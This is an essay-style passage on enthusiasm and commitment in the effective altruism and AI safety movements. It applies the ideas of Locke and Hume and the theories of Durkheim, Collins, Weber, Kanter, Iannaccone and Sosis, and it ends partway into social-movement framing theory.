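# Enthusiasm, identity and zeal in the effective altruism and AI safety movements

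## The movements and the meaning of enthusiasm

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on what they find. Some give a tenth of their income to charities that hand out malaria nets. Others choose their jobs by the same standard and work on factory farming, pandemics or artificial intelligence (AI). The rationalist community is a somewhat older and looser network around the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason better, and they worried about AI when hardly anyone else did. The AI safety movement includes the researchers, funders, policy groups and protesters who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many people belong to more than one of these groups.

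Some members of the effective altruism and AI safety movements have donated large sums, changed careers and moved to another city to live among others who share the cause, sometimes because they believe that human extinction is at stake. Outsiders tend to find such devotion either admirable or alarming. English speakers once used the word "enthusiasm" for the kind that alarmed them.

### How the movements began

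In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, ran a mailing list called SL4. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he was repeatedly frustrated by how people on the list reasoned. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then worked on AI safety directly, but made less progress than he had hoped. He returned to teaching because he believed that people needed to learn rationality before they could do AI safety research, and that a healthy culture of such people would eventually free him to do the research himself. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 his posts there became the starting material for LessWrong. Activity on the site peaked between 2011 and 2013. After that many of the core writers left for their own blogs,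 a growing circle of friends in the San Francisco Bay Area, and other projects.

The rationalist community, then, formed to address an existing worry about AI. Effective altruism began with poverty, and the worry about AI came later. Giving What We Can, which asks its members to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, started in Oxford in 2009, and the careers service 80,000 Hours followed in February 2011. The people running them needed a legal name for a charity that could include both. They also wanted a noun for "someone who pursues a high impact lifestyle". MacAskill (2014), in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*, recalled that they had no good one and were using the joke "super-hardcore do-gooder".

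In December 2011, seventeen people voted for the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" over fourteen others, including "Rational Altruist Community" and "Effective Utilitarian Community". MacAskill's post dates the vote to the 5th, while his academic chapter *The Definition of Effective Altruism* dates it to the 3rd. He had thought the phrase too abstract to catch on and expected the Centre to have no public presence. The phrase caught on after the philosopher Peter Singer used it in a 2013 TED talk. Readers of MacAskill's post later traced the words back to Yudkowsky in 2007 and to a page on the SL4 wiki from January 2003, so the effective altruism and AI safety circles may have shared the phrase before they had much else in common.

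Over the following decade a large part of EA turned towards existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The case for this is partly arithmetic. An action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive. If the future could hold a thousand times as many people, and they count equally, the same action is worth eight million lives, which few charities can match. The larger figure depends on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. People who expect dangerous AI systems within a couple of decades can take the risk seriously without longtermism, because it threatens people alive today. The weak point in the arithmetic is the one-in-a-million estimate, since nobody can measure an effect that small. With stakes this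 large, even a wild guess can seem to justify an enormous sacrifice.

EA grew steadily until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, bringing down its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been the movement's public face. EA began growing again in 2025. In 2026 a series of public warnings about AI put it back in the news. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes a reviving movement under attack from the White House and parts of Silicon Valley.

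### Donors, researchers, policy staff and protesters

Much of that criticism treats four groups of people as one. The largest group by money has the least to do with AI. Lucas Moore of Giving What We Can counts more than 70 organisations that find effective charities or raise money for them. Moore (2026) estimates in *updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that about half of the money they moved went to global health, about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks (pandemics as well as AI) and about 10% to animal welfare.

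Moore calls this a rough look. Two institutions account for about 80% of the total. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, sent everything it moved in 2025 to global health. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, put about half of its money into catastrophic risks. Without Coefficient Giving, the share for global health rises to about 70% and the share for catastrophic risks drops to about 10%. A donor who gives through GiveWell is paying for bednets, malaria medicine and vitamin A, and may have no opinion about AI. Frazier (2024) wrote in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that EA had "eventually morphed" into a concern with threats to humanity's long-term survival. That description fits Coefficient Giving's grants much better than the rest of the money.

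AI safety researchers test how AI systems behave, study their inner workings and record their failures. By a rough count, about 600 people did this technical work full time in 2025, and about 500 more worked on governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022 the two fields together had about 400 people. The count covers organisations that people recognise as AI safety organisations, so it probably misses many academics. Many of these researchers were never part of EA. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) writes that the field now has its own training programmes and attracts people who care about AI for its own sake. Olvera, who came to EA as a diplomat and later moved into AI policy, thinks AI safety is becoming a separate movement and says many people who work in it would rather not carry the EA label.

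Policy organisations often share funders with the researchers, and staff move between the two, but policy organisations focus on governments. They analyse export controls on computer chips, brief legislators and comment on draft laws. Someone can do this work well even if they think extinction is unlikely. Protest groups demand far more drastic action. PauseAI, founded in 2023, holds street protests calling on developers to stop building the most powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe.

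Journalists tend to base their picture of the whole field on its most pessimistic members, who put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 50%. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for that outlook in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Olvera calls this wing a loud minority and points out that MacAskill, a founder of EA, found the book disappointing. Olvera is an insider relying on personal acquaintance, in an essay written to defend the movement, so this evidence shows that the disagreement exists but not how many people are on each side. The pessimists and the protesters are also not quite the same people, since a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be enough to make many people protest.

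### Enthusiasm as an insult and as a description

"Enthusiasm" comes from the Greek *entheos*, meaning "filled with a god". Carter-Chand (2022), reviewing Monique Scheer's *Enthusiasm*, explains that English speakers in the seventeenth century turned it into a term of abuse for radical religious movements, and that opponents of the Quakers, the Methodists and later the Salvation Army used it. Locke made the case against enthusiasm in a chapter he added to the fourth edition of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1700, along with another on the association of ideas. Boespflug and Pasnau, in *Locke on Enthusiasm*, read both chapters as explaining how people come to be so badly wrong about the world. Anstey, in *Locke, the Quakers and Enthusiasm*, argues that Locke was thinking chiefly of the Quakers, who held that God inspires believers directly.

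Locke argues that a lover of truth holds no proposition with more assurance than its proofs warrant. Any surplus must come from something else, such as inclination or vanity. Suppose a man says that God has shown him that something is true. If he can also see by reason that it is true, he does not need the revelation. If he believes it because God revealed it, he needs some ground for thinking that God did. Locke finds that the man's only ground is how firmly he believes it, which is circular because his belief rests on the revelation.

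Zealots on opposite sides are equally firm. As Locke wrote, "Crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight". Firmness is not a sign of error either. Locke allowed that God might really enlighten people, but he asked them to check the result against reason and scripture. How strongly people believe that AI will kill everybody, or that it won't, does not show who is right, but it may explain what they do. Locke thought that enthusiasm, once it took hold, drove people's actions more powerfully than reason and revelation combined.

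Hume, in *Of Superstition and Enthusiasm*, was more interested in the social consequences. He traced superstition to fear, melancholy and weakness, which drive people to priests who will appease unknown powers for them. Enthusiasm, he thought, comes from hope, pride and a warm imagination, and enthusiasts feel close enough to God to do without a priest. He therefore predicted that enthusiastic sects would start out furious but soon calm down, because they have no clergy with an interest in sustaining their zeal and no rites to carry it into everyday life. He also considered them friends of civil liberty. The English sects that had once been "such dangerous bigots" had by his time become free reasoners, and he thought the Quakers had gone furthest.

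A movement that warns of human extinction seems to fit both of Hume's categories. Its members dread a vast harm from an agent that does not exist yet, which sounds like superstition, and they trust their own reasoning over established opinion, which sounds like enthusiasm. Critics attack both traits. They call people in AI safety "doomers" and accuse wealthy EA donors of thinking that they alone know how to give.

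The word "enthusiasm" was already losing its purely religious meaning in Hume's lifetime. Rosen's *The Poison of Enthusiasm* quotes a 1737 letter in which Hume resolves not to be "an enthusiast in philosophy" while blaming other people's enthusiasms. Vogelaar's *Understanding enthusiasm* (2026) traces how enthusiasm regained respect. The Earl of Shaftesbury argued in 1708 that good sense could make it a force for good. Immanuel Kant distinguished it from *Schwärmerei*, the delusion of direct inspiration, and defined it as the idea of the good joined with strong feeling. He still called it blind, because an enthusiast can choose the wrong goal, or useless means to a good one. Effective altruists might well reply that their movement exists to correct that blindness. In the twentieth century, Nazi mass rallies made philosophers suspicious of enthusiasm again.

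Scholars of emotion now mostly use the word, or the idea, without disapproval. The sociologists Goodwin and Jasper, in *Emotions and Social Movements*, treat feeling as an ordinary part of all political action, and describe their field's discovery of this as "recognizing the obvious". Scheer, who studied German Protestants of the late nineteenth and early twenty-first centuries, defines enthusiasm as "the mediation of conviction through emotional practice", meaning that people make a conviction real to themselves by practising certain feelings, with the body as well as the mind. Scheer found this in quiet churches as much as in noisy ones. Members of the established churches judged whether a feeling was genuine by its depth, charismatic worshippers judged by its intensity, and each side thought the other was faking. A cool manner is therefore a poor guide to the commitment of a group such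 as effective altruists, who deliberately cultivate a dispassionate style.

In this neutral sense, enthusiasm is a shared, emotionally charged commitment to a cause. Zeal is commitment strong enough to outweigh the usual drawbacks, other loyalties or doubt. But people still use the old sense. When the New York Post called EA a "wacky cult", it meant more than that members care a great deal. A critic who calls a movement zealous usually means both that its members are strongly committed and that commitment has replaced their judgement, and then uses evidence of the commitment to support both claims. In the late nineteenth century, for example, established Protestants in Germany took the Salvation Army's shouting and weeping as proof that its converts were shallow and manipulated. Carter-Chand, who has studied the Salvation Army in Germany, suspects that some of this criticism came from middle-class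 distaste for the working class.

### Agreement, identification and costly action

"Commitment" can mean agreeing with an idea, identifying with the group that promotes it, or making large sacrifices to act on it, and any of these can occur without the others. MacAskill wanted a definition of effective altruism that people of many moral views could endorse, which makes it easy to agree with, since few people object to doing as much good as they can. Plenty of people who agree avoid the name, and some call themselves "EA-adjacent". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was a key figure in EA's early days, according to eNCA, and now keeps his distance from it. A donor may give away a fifth of their salary on GiveWell's advice and never meet another effective altruist.

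The best figures on the size of EA show how easily these things blur. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, sorted the people who used the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes in 2025 into tiers:

| The Centre's label | People in 2025 | Typical ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 58,000 | Viewing three pages of the website; clicking a link in the newsletter |
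| Actively involved | 10,000 | Going to a regional conference; finishing an introductory course |
| Committing to impact | 4,900 | Going to an EA Global conference; being highly engaged in a supported group |
| Actualizing impact | About 2,700 | Recent contact with the programmes, plus a job that the Centre rates as high-impact |

The labels describe states of mind, but they are assigned from behaviour, most of which takes little effort. A hostile journalist who reads three pages counts as "exploring". About 2,900 people in the "committing" tier got there by attending a conference, which takes a weekend and some money. Li and colleagues used public LinkedIn profiles for the top tier, but a job in AI safety or philanthropy can be a real sacrifice for one person and a well-paid step up for another. They acknowledge that this tier leaves out donations, so giving away a fifth of a salary does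 not count towards it. None of the tiers measures whether people think of themselves as effective altruists.

Members' statements about identity also need careful reading. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian non-profit, told a reporter that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". But he said this at EA Global in New York, and the founders had looked in 2011 for a word for a kind of person. He may still be right about himself. Statements about belief can instead overstate conviction. Olvera came away from many conversations with the most pessimistic wing of AI safety thinking that more of them see a real but smaller chance of extinction than truly believe in odds above 50%, and that they speak with certainty to get people to act. If so, anyone who judges the wing's zeal by its public statements will overestimate it.

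## Theories of ritual, sacrifice and charisma

A good argument can convince someone in an afternoon that AI is dangerous or that bednets save lives cheaply, but most people who accept such an argument go back to what they were doing. Sociologists and psychologists have studied the exceptions for more than a century, mostly in churches, sects, communes and armies, and have proposed several explanations of how a group turns agreement into commitment that lasts for years. Hardly any of these researchers had effective altruism in mind. Their theories help explain EA and AI safety only where they make testable predictions about these movements, which several of them struggle to do.

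### Gatherings and emotional energy

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim set out the oldest of these theories in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912), relying on other people's reports about Aboriginal Australians. According to those reports, people spent much of the year looking for food in small, scattered groups, and from time to time a whole clan came together for ceremonies and sang and danced through the night. Durkheim argued that the gathering produced an excitement nobody could have reached alone, which he called collective effervescence. The dancers felt that a power outside them had taken hold. Durkheim thought this power was real and came from the assembled group. The dancers credited it to their clan's totem, the animal or plant whose emblem stood in front of them, and so the emblem became sacred.

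None of this requires a god, and one of Durkheim's examples was the French Revolution, when public enthusiasm made Fatherland, Liberty and Reason sacred. The feeling fades once people disperse, so a group has to keep meeting. If Durkheim was right, members' devotion should rise after each large gathering and fall until the next. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard complained in 1965 that the theory is circular, because the rites create the excitement, the excitement creates the beliefs, and the beliefs are the reason people hold the rites.

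The American sociologist Randall Collins applied the theory to encounters as small as a conversation between two people. His *Interaction Ritual Chains* starts with people who are separated from outsiders and physically close enough to pick up each other's voices, gestures and expressions. They attend to the same thing, know that the others are attending to it too, and share a mood. Attention and mood strengthen each other, and people fall into a common rhythm of talking, nodding and laughing. When this works, they come away feeling that they belong together. They also have words or objects that stand for the group, and get angry when somebody insults these symbols. Each person gains some emotional energy, Collins's term for confidence and drive. The energy runs down over time, so people look for the kind of encounter that last supplied it, and these repeated encounters form the "chain" in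 his title.

Suppose a student who worries about AI, and whose friends find this odd, goes to a weekend conference on AI safety. The student talks with a researcher for half an hour. Neither looks at a phone, and both fear the same thing. By Sunday evening the student has had ten of these conversations, and terms the student had only read online now bring particular people to mind. The student goes home and applies for a job in the field. The mood does not have to be pleasant, because people can also draw energy from shared grief or dread. Talking about extinction with friends may therefore leave someone more energetic than reading about it alone. In a group house, where members of the movement live together, dinner can renew the feeling every evening before it fades.

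Collins allows for failed, empty and forced rituals. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any meeting that doesn't leave people full of drive can be classed as a failed ritual. Critics also object that Collins begins once people have assembled and neglects the relationships that brought them there.

Collins's claim about physical presence is easier to test. Econlib's *Sociological Man* quotes his prediction that people who lose face-to-face contact will be more depressed and distrustful, and will have less energy and solidarity. The rationalist community formed around blog posts, which seems to count against the claim, but many of its core writers ended up in a circle of friends in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Collins would have expected. Conference organisers with more applicants than places could test the claim by choosing attendees by lottery. If Collins is right, applicants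 who got in should work harder for the cause than equally keen applicants who didn't, and the gap should shrink over the following months unless the attendees meet again.

### Shared ordeals and identity fusion

Some people would die for a group, and a weekend of good conversation seems too mild to explain why. In 2009, the psychologist William Swann and his colleagues proposed that such people experience "identity fusion", a feeling of oneness with the group. An older view of group identity held that people lose sight of themselves as individuals when they act as group members. In Swann's account, fused people keep a strong sense of self and take an attack on the group as an attack on themselves.

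Swann's team measured fusion by asking people which drawing of two circles, a small one for the self and a large one for the group, best fit their relationship to the group. Those who chose the drawing with the small circle wholly inside the large one counted as fused. In later experiments, the team gave Spaniards versions of the trolley problem in which someone can stop a runaway trolley from killing several people by jumping in front of it. Fused Spaniards were far more likely than non-fused ones to say they would jump to save other Spaniards.

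The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse has studied what causes fusion. He distinguishes rare, frightening rites, such as painful initiations, from calm, frequent ones, such as weekly sermons. A frightening rite binds a small group of people who remember exactly who was there. Weekly sermons can unite a huge population of strangers who share a doctrine, but the bond is weaker. In 2011 Whitehouse, Swann and others surveyed 179 Libyan revolutionaries. When asked to choose the one group they felt most fused with, nearly half of the front-line fighters picked their battalion over their family, compared with just over a quarter of those who had only given logistical support.

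Men who already felt closest to their comrades may have volunteered for the front, so front-line service may not have caused the difference. The trolley answers are weaker evidence, because respondents risked nothing by saying they would die for Spain.

Courses, newsletters and long blog posts are much more like sermons than initiations. Whitehouse's theory therefore suggests that many effective altruists identify with the movement but few are fused with it, and that those few belong to small circles that have been through something frightening together. To test this, researchers could survey people inside and outside such circles, ask about shared ordeals, and return to the same people after the next scandal. If the theory is right, fused members would stay and defend the group, while the rest would quietly stop calling themselves effective altruists. The survey would need to ask about more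 than one group, because someone might be fused with three housemates, or with humanity as a whole, and feel very little for effective altruism.

### Charismatic leaders and their successors

In *Economy and Society*, published after he died in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber defined charisma as a quality that makes followers treat somebody as having exceptional powers, whether or not the person really has them. A charismatic leader, such as a prophet or war hero, pays no salaries and follows no rulebook. The disciples serve out of personal devotion and live on gifts or plunder. This kind of authority is unstable because followers drift away if the leader stops producing miracles or victories.

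Weber used the term "routinisation of charisma" for how a movement changes when its leader dies and its followers grow older and want a secure living. The group may look for a successor by fixed signs, as Tibetan Buddhists do for the Dalai Lama. The old leader may name an heir, or the authority may pass down a family. Authority can also belong to an office, so that a bishop with no personal gifts can still ordain priests. In each case, rules and salaries gradually replace devotion to a person. Hume expected enthusiastic sects to calm down because they had no clergy, whereas in Weber's account a movement calms down as it acquires one.

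Effective altruism has plainly acquired a staff, but it is less clear that it ever had a prophet in Weber's sense. The closest match is Yudkowsky among the early rationalists. LessWrong's decline after 2013 fits Weber's theory, but any website would lose readers if its best writers stopped posting.

A fairer test would compare members who joined because they admired a particular person with members who joined through a course or a job. If that person fails or is disgraced, the first group should leave in much greater numbers. Sam Bankman-Fried's fall in 2022 is a natural case to study, but it also eliminated a great deal of grant money, so it is hard to tell whether people left because they had lost a hero or because they had lost their funding.

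The usual complaint about charisma is that observers infer it from followers' devotion and then use it to explain that devotion. Peter Worsley, an anthropologist who studied the cargo cults of Melanesia, thought that much of the causation ran the other way, and that followers elevate a leader who voices what they already want. If that happened in AI safety, Yudkowsky's readers were worried, or ready to be worried, before they found him.

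### Groups that want the whole person

In *Greedy Institutions* (1974), Lewis Coser, another American sociologist, described organisations that seek exclusive and undivided loyalty. They weaken their members' outside ties rather than physically confining them as a prison does, and members usually cooperate because they believe in the work. Coser's examples range from the Jesuits and Lenin's Bolsheviks to live-in servants and housewives.

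A member of the AI safety movement might have an employer, a landlord, a partner and most of their friends inside it. A critical essay in The New Atlantis describes group houses and four-day rationality workshops that cost $3,900 per person, and sees no limit to how much "time, money, and identity" a person can hand over. The essay attributes this to the philosophy. If the aim is to do the most good, no particular amount is obviously enough, so a member who wants to stop has to find a reason outside the philosophy. This would be an unusual case of what Coser calls greed, because no organisation has to make the demands. But the essay also quotes Julia Wise, a former president of Giving What We Can, advising people to take the parts of the philosophy that work for them. The essay argues that the philosophy cannot support this advice, but plenty of members follow it, and Coser's theory concerns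 what groups do to people's lives, whatever their arguments imply.

Coser's category is broad enough to cover both Bolsheviks and housewives, so it can also cover a start-up or a demanding marriage. It becomes useful when it predicts which of two members with the same doubts will leave first. A member whose job, home and friends all come from the movement should take longer to leave than one who has family nearby and a job outside it. A study testing this would have to follow people from the time they joined, because those with few outside ties may be more likely to join in the first place.

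In *Commitment and Community* (1972), Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared thirty nineteenth-century American communes, nine that lasted at least 25 years and twenty-one that didn't, and looked for practices that the long-lived ones shared. She grouped these practices into six "commitment mechanisms". Sacrifice and investment give members more to lose by leaving. Renunciation and communion move affection from outsiders to the group. Mortification breaks down members' old sense of self, and transcendence gives them something larger to believe in. Kanter saw both celibacy and free love as forms of renunciation, because both stop couples from putting each other first.

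The table sets her communes beside two other cases that she did not study.

| Mechanism | Nineteenth-century communes | EA and AI safety | Trainee hospital doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Giving up alcohol, meat or sex | Giving away income, giving up meat | Giving up sleep and weekends |
| Investment | Handing over property for good | Years spent on skills that few employers want | Years of training, often in debt |
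| Renunciation | Avoiding outsiders, discouraging couples | Moving city to live among members | Losing touch with friends outside medicine |
| Communion | Shared work, meals and songs | Group houses and conferences | Night shifts and black humour |
| Mortification | Confession and group criticism | Listing one's own errors in public | Criticism in front of colleagues |
| Transcendence | Awe of a leader or doctrine | Protecting everyone who might ever live | Saving lives |

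The most serious objection to these theories is that examples to fit them are so easy to find. Almost any group that has held together will have some rituals, some sacrifices and somebody whom people admire. Writers who already believe that effective altruism is a cult can find all six of Kanter's mechanisms in it, but so can admirers who would call the same things friendship and hard work. Finding the mechanisms shows little until someone has looked just as hard for them in groups that fell apart.

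People who borrow Kanter's list tend to forget that she also studied groups that fell apart, but her comparison has other problems. As Bader, Mencken and Parker point out in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), every commune in her sample that lasted 25 years was religious, so religion might explain both the strict practices and the long life. Critics have also asked why 25 years should count as success, when a commune might do everything its founders wanted in five. Later work gives her some support. According to *The Success of American Communes*, Hugh Gardner measured commitment in more recent communes with an index of their demands for time, money, abstinence and renunciation, and found that the more successful ones demanded more. But according to Bader and colleagues, Gardner also found that sharing property shortened a commune's life, although handing over property is one of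 Kanter's main examples of investment.

A researcher could test Kanter's theory by scoring new effective altruism local groups and group houses on her six mechanisms in their first year, then checking five years later which still exist. The theory would fail if the high scorers had closed as often as the rest.

### Why strict groups can thrive

Economists have tried to explain why many strict churches grow even though their members could leave for churches that don't ban dancing or require odd clothes. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) offered an explanation that assumes members are perfectly rational and have no special religious motives, and he applied it to secular groups as well. He treated a religion as a club whose members produce the benefits they enjoy. Hymns sound better when everyone sings, and help in a crisis depends on other people turning up. Someone who sits silently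 at the back gets the benefit without adding to it, and if enough people do this, the service is no longer worth attending.

In *Religious Clubs*, Carvalho (2018) uses the Summer of Love to illustrate the problem. In 1967 students settled in the Haight-Ashbury district of San Francisco and gave away food, clothing and medical care. When they came back a year later, the news had spread. People with no interest in the movement's ideals arrived for the free food and rent, and the movement collapsed.

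A simple calculation shows how a rule that seems purely harmful can solve this. Each member of a hypothetical large group has ten hours a week. Half of them give all ten hours to the group and the other half give one. Each member's benefit from the group equals the average number of hours given, which is (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. An hour spent outside the group is worth 0.5 to whoever spends it. The half-hearted members therefore get 5.5 from the group and 4.5 from their nine outside hours, or 10 in all, while the committed members get only 5.5.

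Now the group adopts a stigma, perhaps a strange haircut, that makes each outside hour less pleasant by 1.2. A half-hearted member, who spends nine hours outside the group, loses 9 × 1.2 = 10.8. Membership can return at most 10, and only if every member spends all ten hours on the group. Staying half-hearted is therefore worse than leaving, because someone who leaves can grow out the haircut and enjoy all ten hours without the penalty.

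| Choice | No stigma, average 5.5 | Stigma, average 5.5 | Stigma, average 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give ten hours | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Give one hour | 10 | −0.8 | 3.7 |
| Leave the group | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the stigma in place, each half-hearted member either leaves or commits fully, and with these numbers those who commit are slightly better off than those who leave. Once they have all chosen, the average rises to 10, and the benefit to members who were already committed nearly doubles. The converts get the same benefit as they did before the stigma, and the haircut no longer hurts anyone because nobody has any outside hours left. Carvalho calls the two effects screening, which keeps out people who won't contribute, and substitution, which moves members' time from outside activities into the group. Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) suggests that on this theory a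 growing church tells people to "fish or cut bait", meaning to commit or leave.

The result depends on what else members could do with their time. Someone whose outside hours are worth 2 each would get 20 from ten of them, and so leaves even a perfectly committed group. Strictness therefore tends to drive away the people with the best prospects elsewhere, which would be a serious loss for a movement that recruits programmers and economists.

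It is hard to tell from real churches whether sacrifice screens people or whether some people just like sacrifice. *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs* (Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues, 2013) studied the question in a laboratory, without doctrine or group identity. The experimenters put 120 George Mason University students in groups of four and gave each student ten tokens. A token that a student kept paid one unit of experimental money. A token put into the common pot paid 0.4 to each of the four members, including the giver, for a total of 1.6. In some rounds, students could also choose to reduce the value of their own kept tokens to between 0.95 and 0.55, and the experimenters grouped them with others who had made similar choices.

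Free riders, the students who planned to give nothing whatever the others gave, joined the sacrificing groups about 16% of the time, compared with 42% to 59% for the other types. In the first round with sacrifice, students who had already played the ordinary game put an average of 3.75 tokens into the pot if they were in a sacrificing group and 1.34 if they were not. Among students new to the game, the averages were 4.89 and 2.50. Groups that sacrificed more had slightly higher total earnings, even though they had devalued some of their tokens.

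So the mechanism can work among secular strangers, at least in a two-and-a-half-hour experiment that paid about $23. Some free riders still got into the sacrificing groups, and even in those groups the students kept more than half of their tokens. When first asked, most of the students (69 of 120) chose the smallest sacrifice on offer, which corresponds to choosing a less strict church.

Later versions of the model fit effective altruism better than the original does. In Carvalho and Mark Koyama's version, members can contribute money as well as time. When members earn little, a group does best by demanding their time and making life outside the group unattractive. When they earn a lot, it does better to relax the rules, let them pursue their careers and collect donations. This model would roughly predict a movement of well-paid people that asks for a tenth of their income and otherwise leaves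 them alone. AI safety organisations need researchers' hours more than small donations, so the model also implies that their circles will ask more of people's lives than charities such as GiveWell ask of donors, which a comparison of the two could test.

Carvalho adds that strange beliefs, like strange clothes, can keep most outsiders away, which helps people mix with others who share their tastes. Some people may then join a group because they can entertain its beliefs more easily than others can, without holding them very deeply. If this happens in AI safety, some members who talk about extinction are partly showing what kind of people they like to be around.

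Iannaccone's theory is also easy to fit to the facts afterward. Any odd custom in a thriving group can be explained as useful screening, and if the group shrinks, one can always say that it was too strict. Effective altruism offers a chance to make a prediction in advance, because its label became more embarrassing after 2022. Like the half-hearted members in the example, people who call themselves "EA-adjacent" keep the contacts and avoid the stigma. If the model holds, the loosely attached should have left in the largest numbers, and the average member who stayed should now give more than before. But unlike an odd custom, the scandal may also have made the group itself less worth belonging to, in which case committed members would leave too.

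### Costly signals and the nineteenth-century communes

In Iannaccone's model, a sacrifice changes how members spend their time, but it can also change what other people believe about them. Sosis (2003), in *Why aren't we all Hutterites?*, builds on the anthropologist William Irons's idea that religious observance is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. Long prayers and dietary rules burden everyone, but they burden nonbelievers much more, so people who keep them up for years are probably sincere and their neighbours can trust them. A pledge to give away a tenth of one's income can be a costly signal in the same way.

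Henrich's *Evolution of Costly Displays* focuses more on how a sacrifice affects the people who see it. Someone who says that a strange mushroom is safe becomes much more persuasive after eating it. Henrich argues that people more readily adopt a belief from someone whose actions would be foolish if they didn't hold it. By that reasoning, newcomers should take AI risk more seriously when they hear about it from a researcher who gave up a large salary over it than when they hear the same argument from someone who gave up nothing. An experiment could test this by varying the speaker's history and keeping the argument fixed. The sacrifice is evidence that the researcher is sincere, but it is much weaker evidence that the researcher is right about AI, because the mushroom eater will know the answer by the next morning and the researcher may wait decades.

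If sacrifices reveal commitment and build trust, groups that demand more of them should last longer. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. Communes suit the question because they survive only if people who share the proceeds keep working. The researchers used historical records to count the sacrifices each commune required, such as giving up alcohol, tobacco or meat, following rules about dress, staying celibate, and limiting contact with outsiders. They then compared these counts with how long the communes lasted.

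The religious communes required more than twice as many sacrifices from their members as the secular ones did. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number of sacrifices made no detectable difference to how long secular communes lasted. Any simple theory of sacrifice has trouble explaining this, since giving up tobacco is as unpleasant for an atheist as for a believer.

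Sosis later explained the difference with an idea from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport. Religious rituals tie demands to claims that no experience can refute. If God forbids coffee, members have no reason to reconsider the rule every year. A secular commune that forbids coffee has to give a reason, such as health or expense, which members can check and reject. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, whom Bader and colleagues quote, pointed to the timing of rewards. Religious communes can "postpone potential failure until the next life", while secular ones promise a better life in this world, and members can see whether it has come.

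One limit of the study is that a commune that lasts has more time to add rules, so longevity may cause strictness as well as result from it. Several of the famous long-lived religious communes also consisted of German-speaking immigrants, who had a shared language to hold them together and fewer places to go if they left.

Bader and colleagues doubt that religion matters much to the survival of modern communes. They used directories published in 1995 and 2000 to see which of 454 American communes had survived the five years between. Religious communes survived more often than the others (86% against 78%), in line with the old pattern, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared communes of similar size, age and property. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, were more likely to survive. Charging a fee to join, pooling income and living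 in the countryside, which Bader and colleagues treat as rough signs of strictness, had no significant effect. Neither did eating together often, which Durkheim and Collins would have expected to help.

This null result is not very strong evidence. Missing data cut the main analysis to 233 communes, most of which survived, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also dropped 96 communes they could not trace, many of which had probably folded. Still, the result suggests that owning its land or having a rich and patient funder may help a group more than ritual does.

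If the nineteenth-century pattern carries over, effective altruism looks more like the secular communes than the religious ones, because it defends its demands with arguments about evidence and cost that members can examine and reject. The work on preventing extinction is harder to place. Members may never learn whether their sacrifices helped prevent a catastrophe, just as believers can't check whether they will be rewarded in the next life. But people in AI safety also forecast what AI systems will do by certain dates, and those forecasts can be publicly proved wrong.

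Kanter's theory and the commune study lead to different predictions about a member who has given up a great deal and then stops believing the argument. Kanter argued that sacrifice makes leaving harder, so this member should stay longer than a doubter who gave up little. If secular sacrifices bind people as weakly as they seem to have done in the communes, the two should leave at about the same time.

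## Theories of social movements

Durkheim, Kanter and Iannaccone mostly explain what happens to people once they belong to a group. They say less about why a particular person joins, or why one cause draws mass protests while another with many sympathisers employs a few hundred specialists. Sociologists of protest have studied these questions since the 1960s. They also study people whom theories of commitment tend to leave out, such as donors who never attend meetings, bystanders, politicians and opponents.

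AI safety is a puzzle for these theories, because many people outside the movement want AI reined in but few have joined it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, cites a survey in which 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Yet for years researchers, funders and policy staff did nearly all the work. When PauseAI helped to organise what it called the largest AI safety protest so far, in London in February 2026, about 300 people came. Timing explains part of this. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, most people had no reason to think about the subject, so there were few sympathisers to organise. Timing doesn't explain why the crowds stayed small afterwards.

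### Framing a warning of extinction

People can put up with a bad situation for decades until somebody persuades them that it is unjust and that they can change it. Sociologists call the account that persuades them a frame. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) divides framing into diagnostic, prognostic and motivational framing. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and its cause, usually with somebody to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy and a way to get it. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves. An organiser in a damp block of flats might tell the tenants that they have mould because the landlord skips repairs, that the council should fine him, and that they should all come to Tuesday's council meeting because he can't evict everyone.

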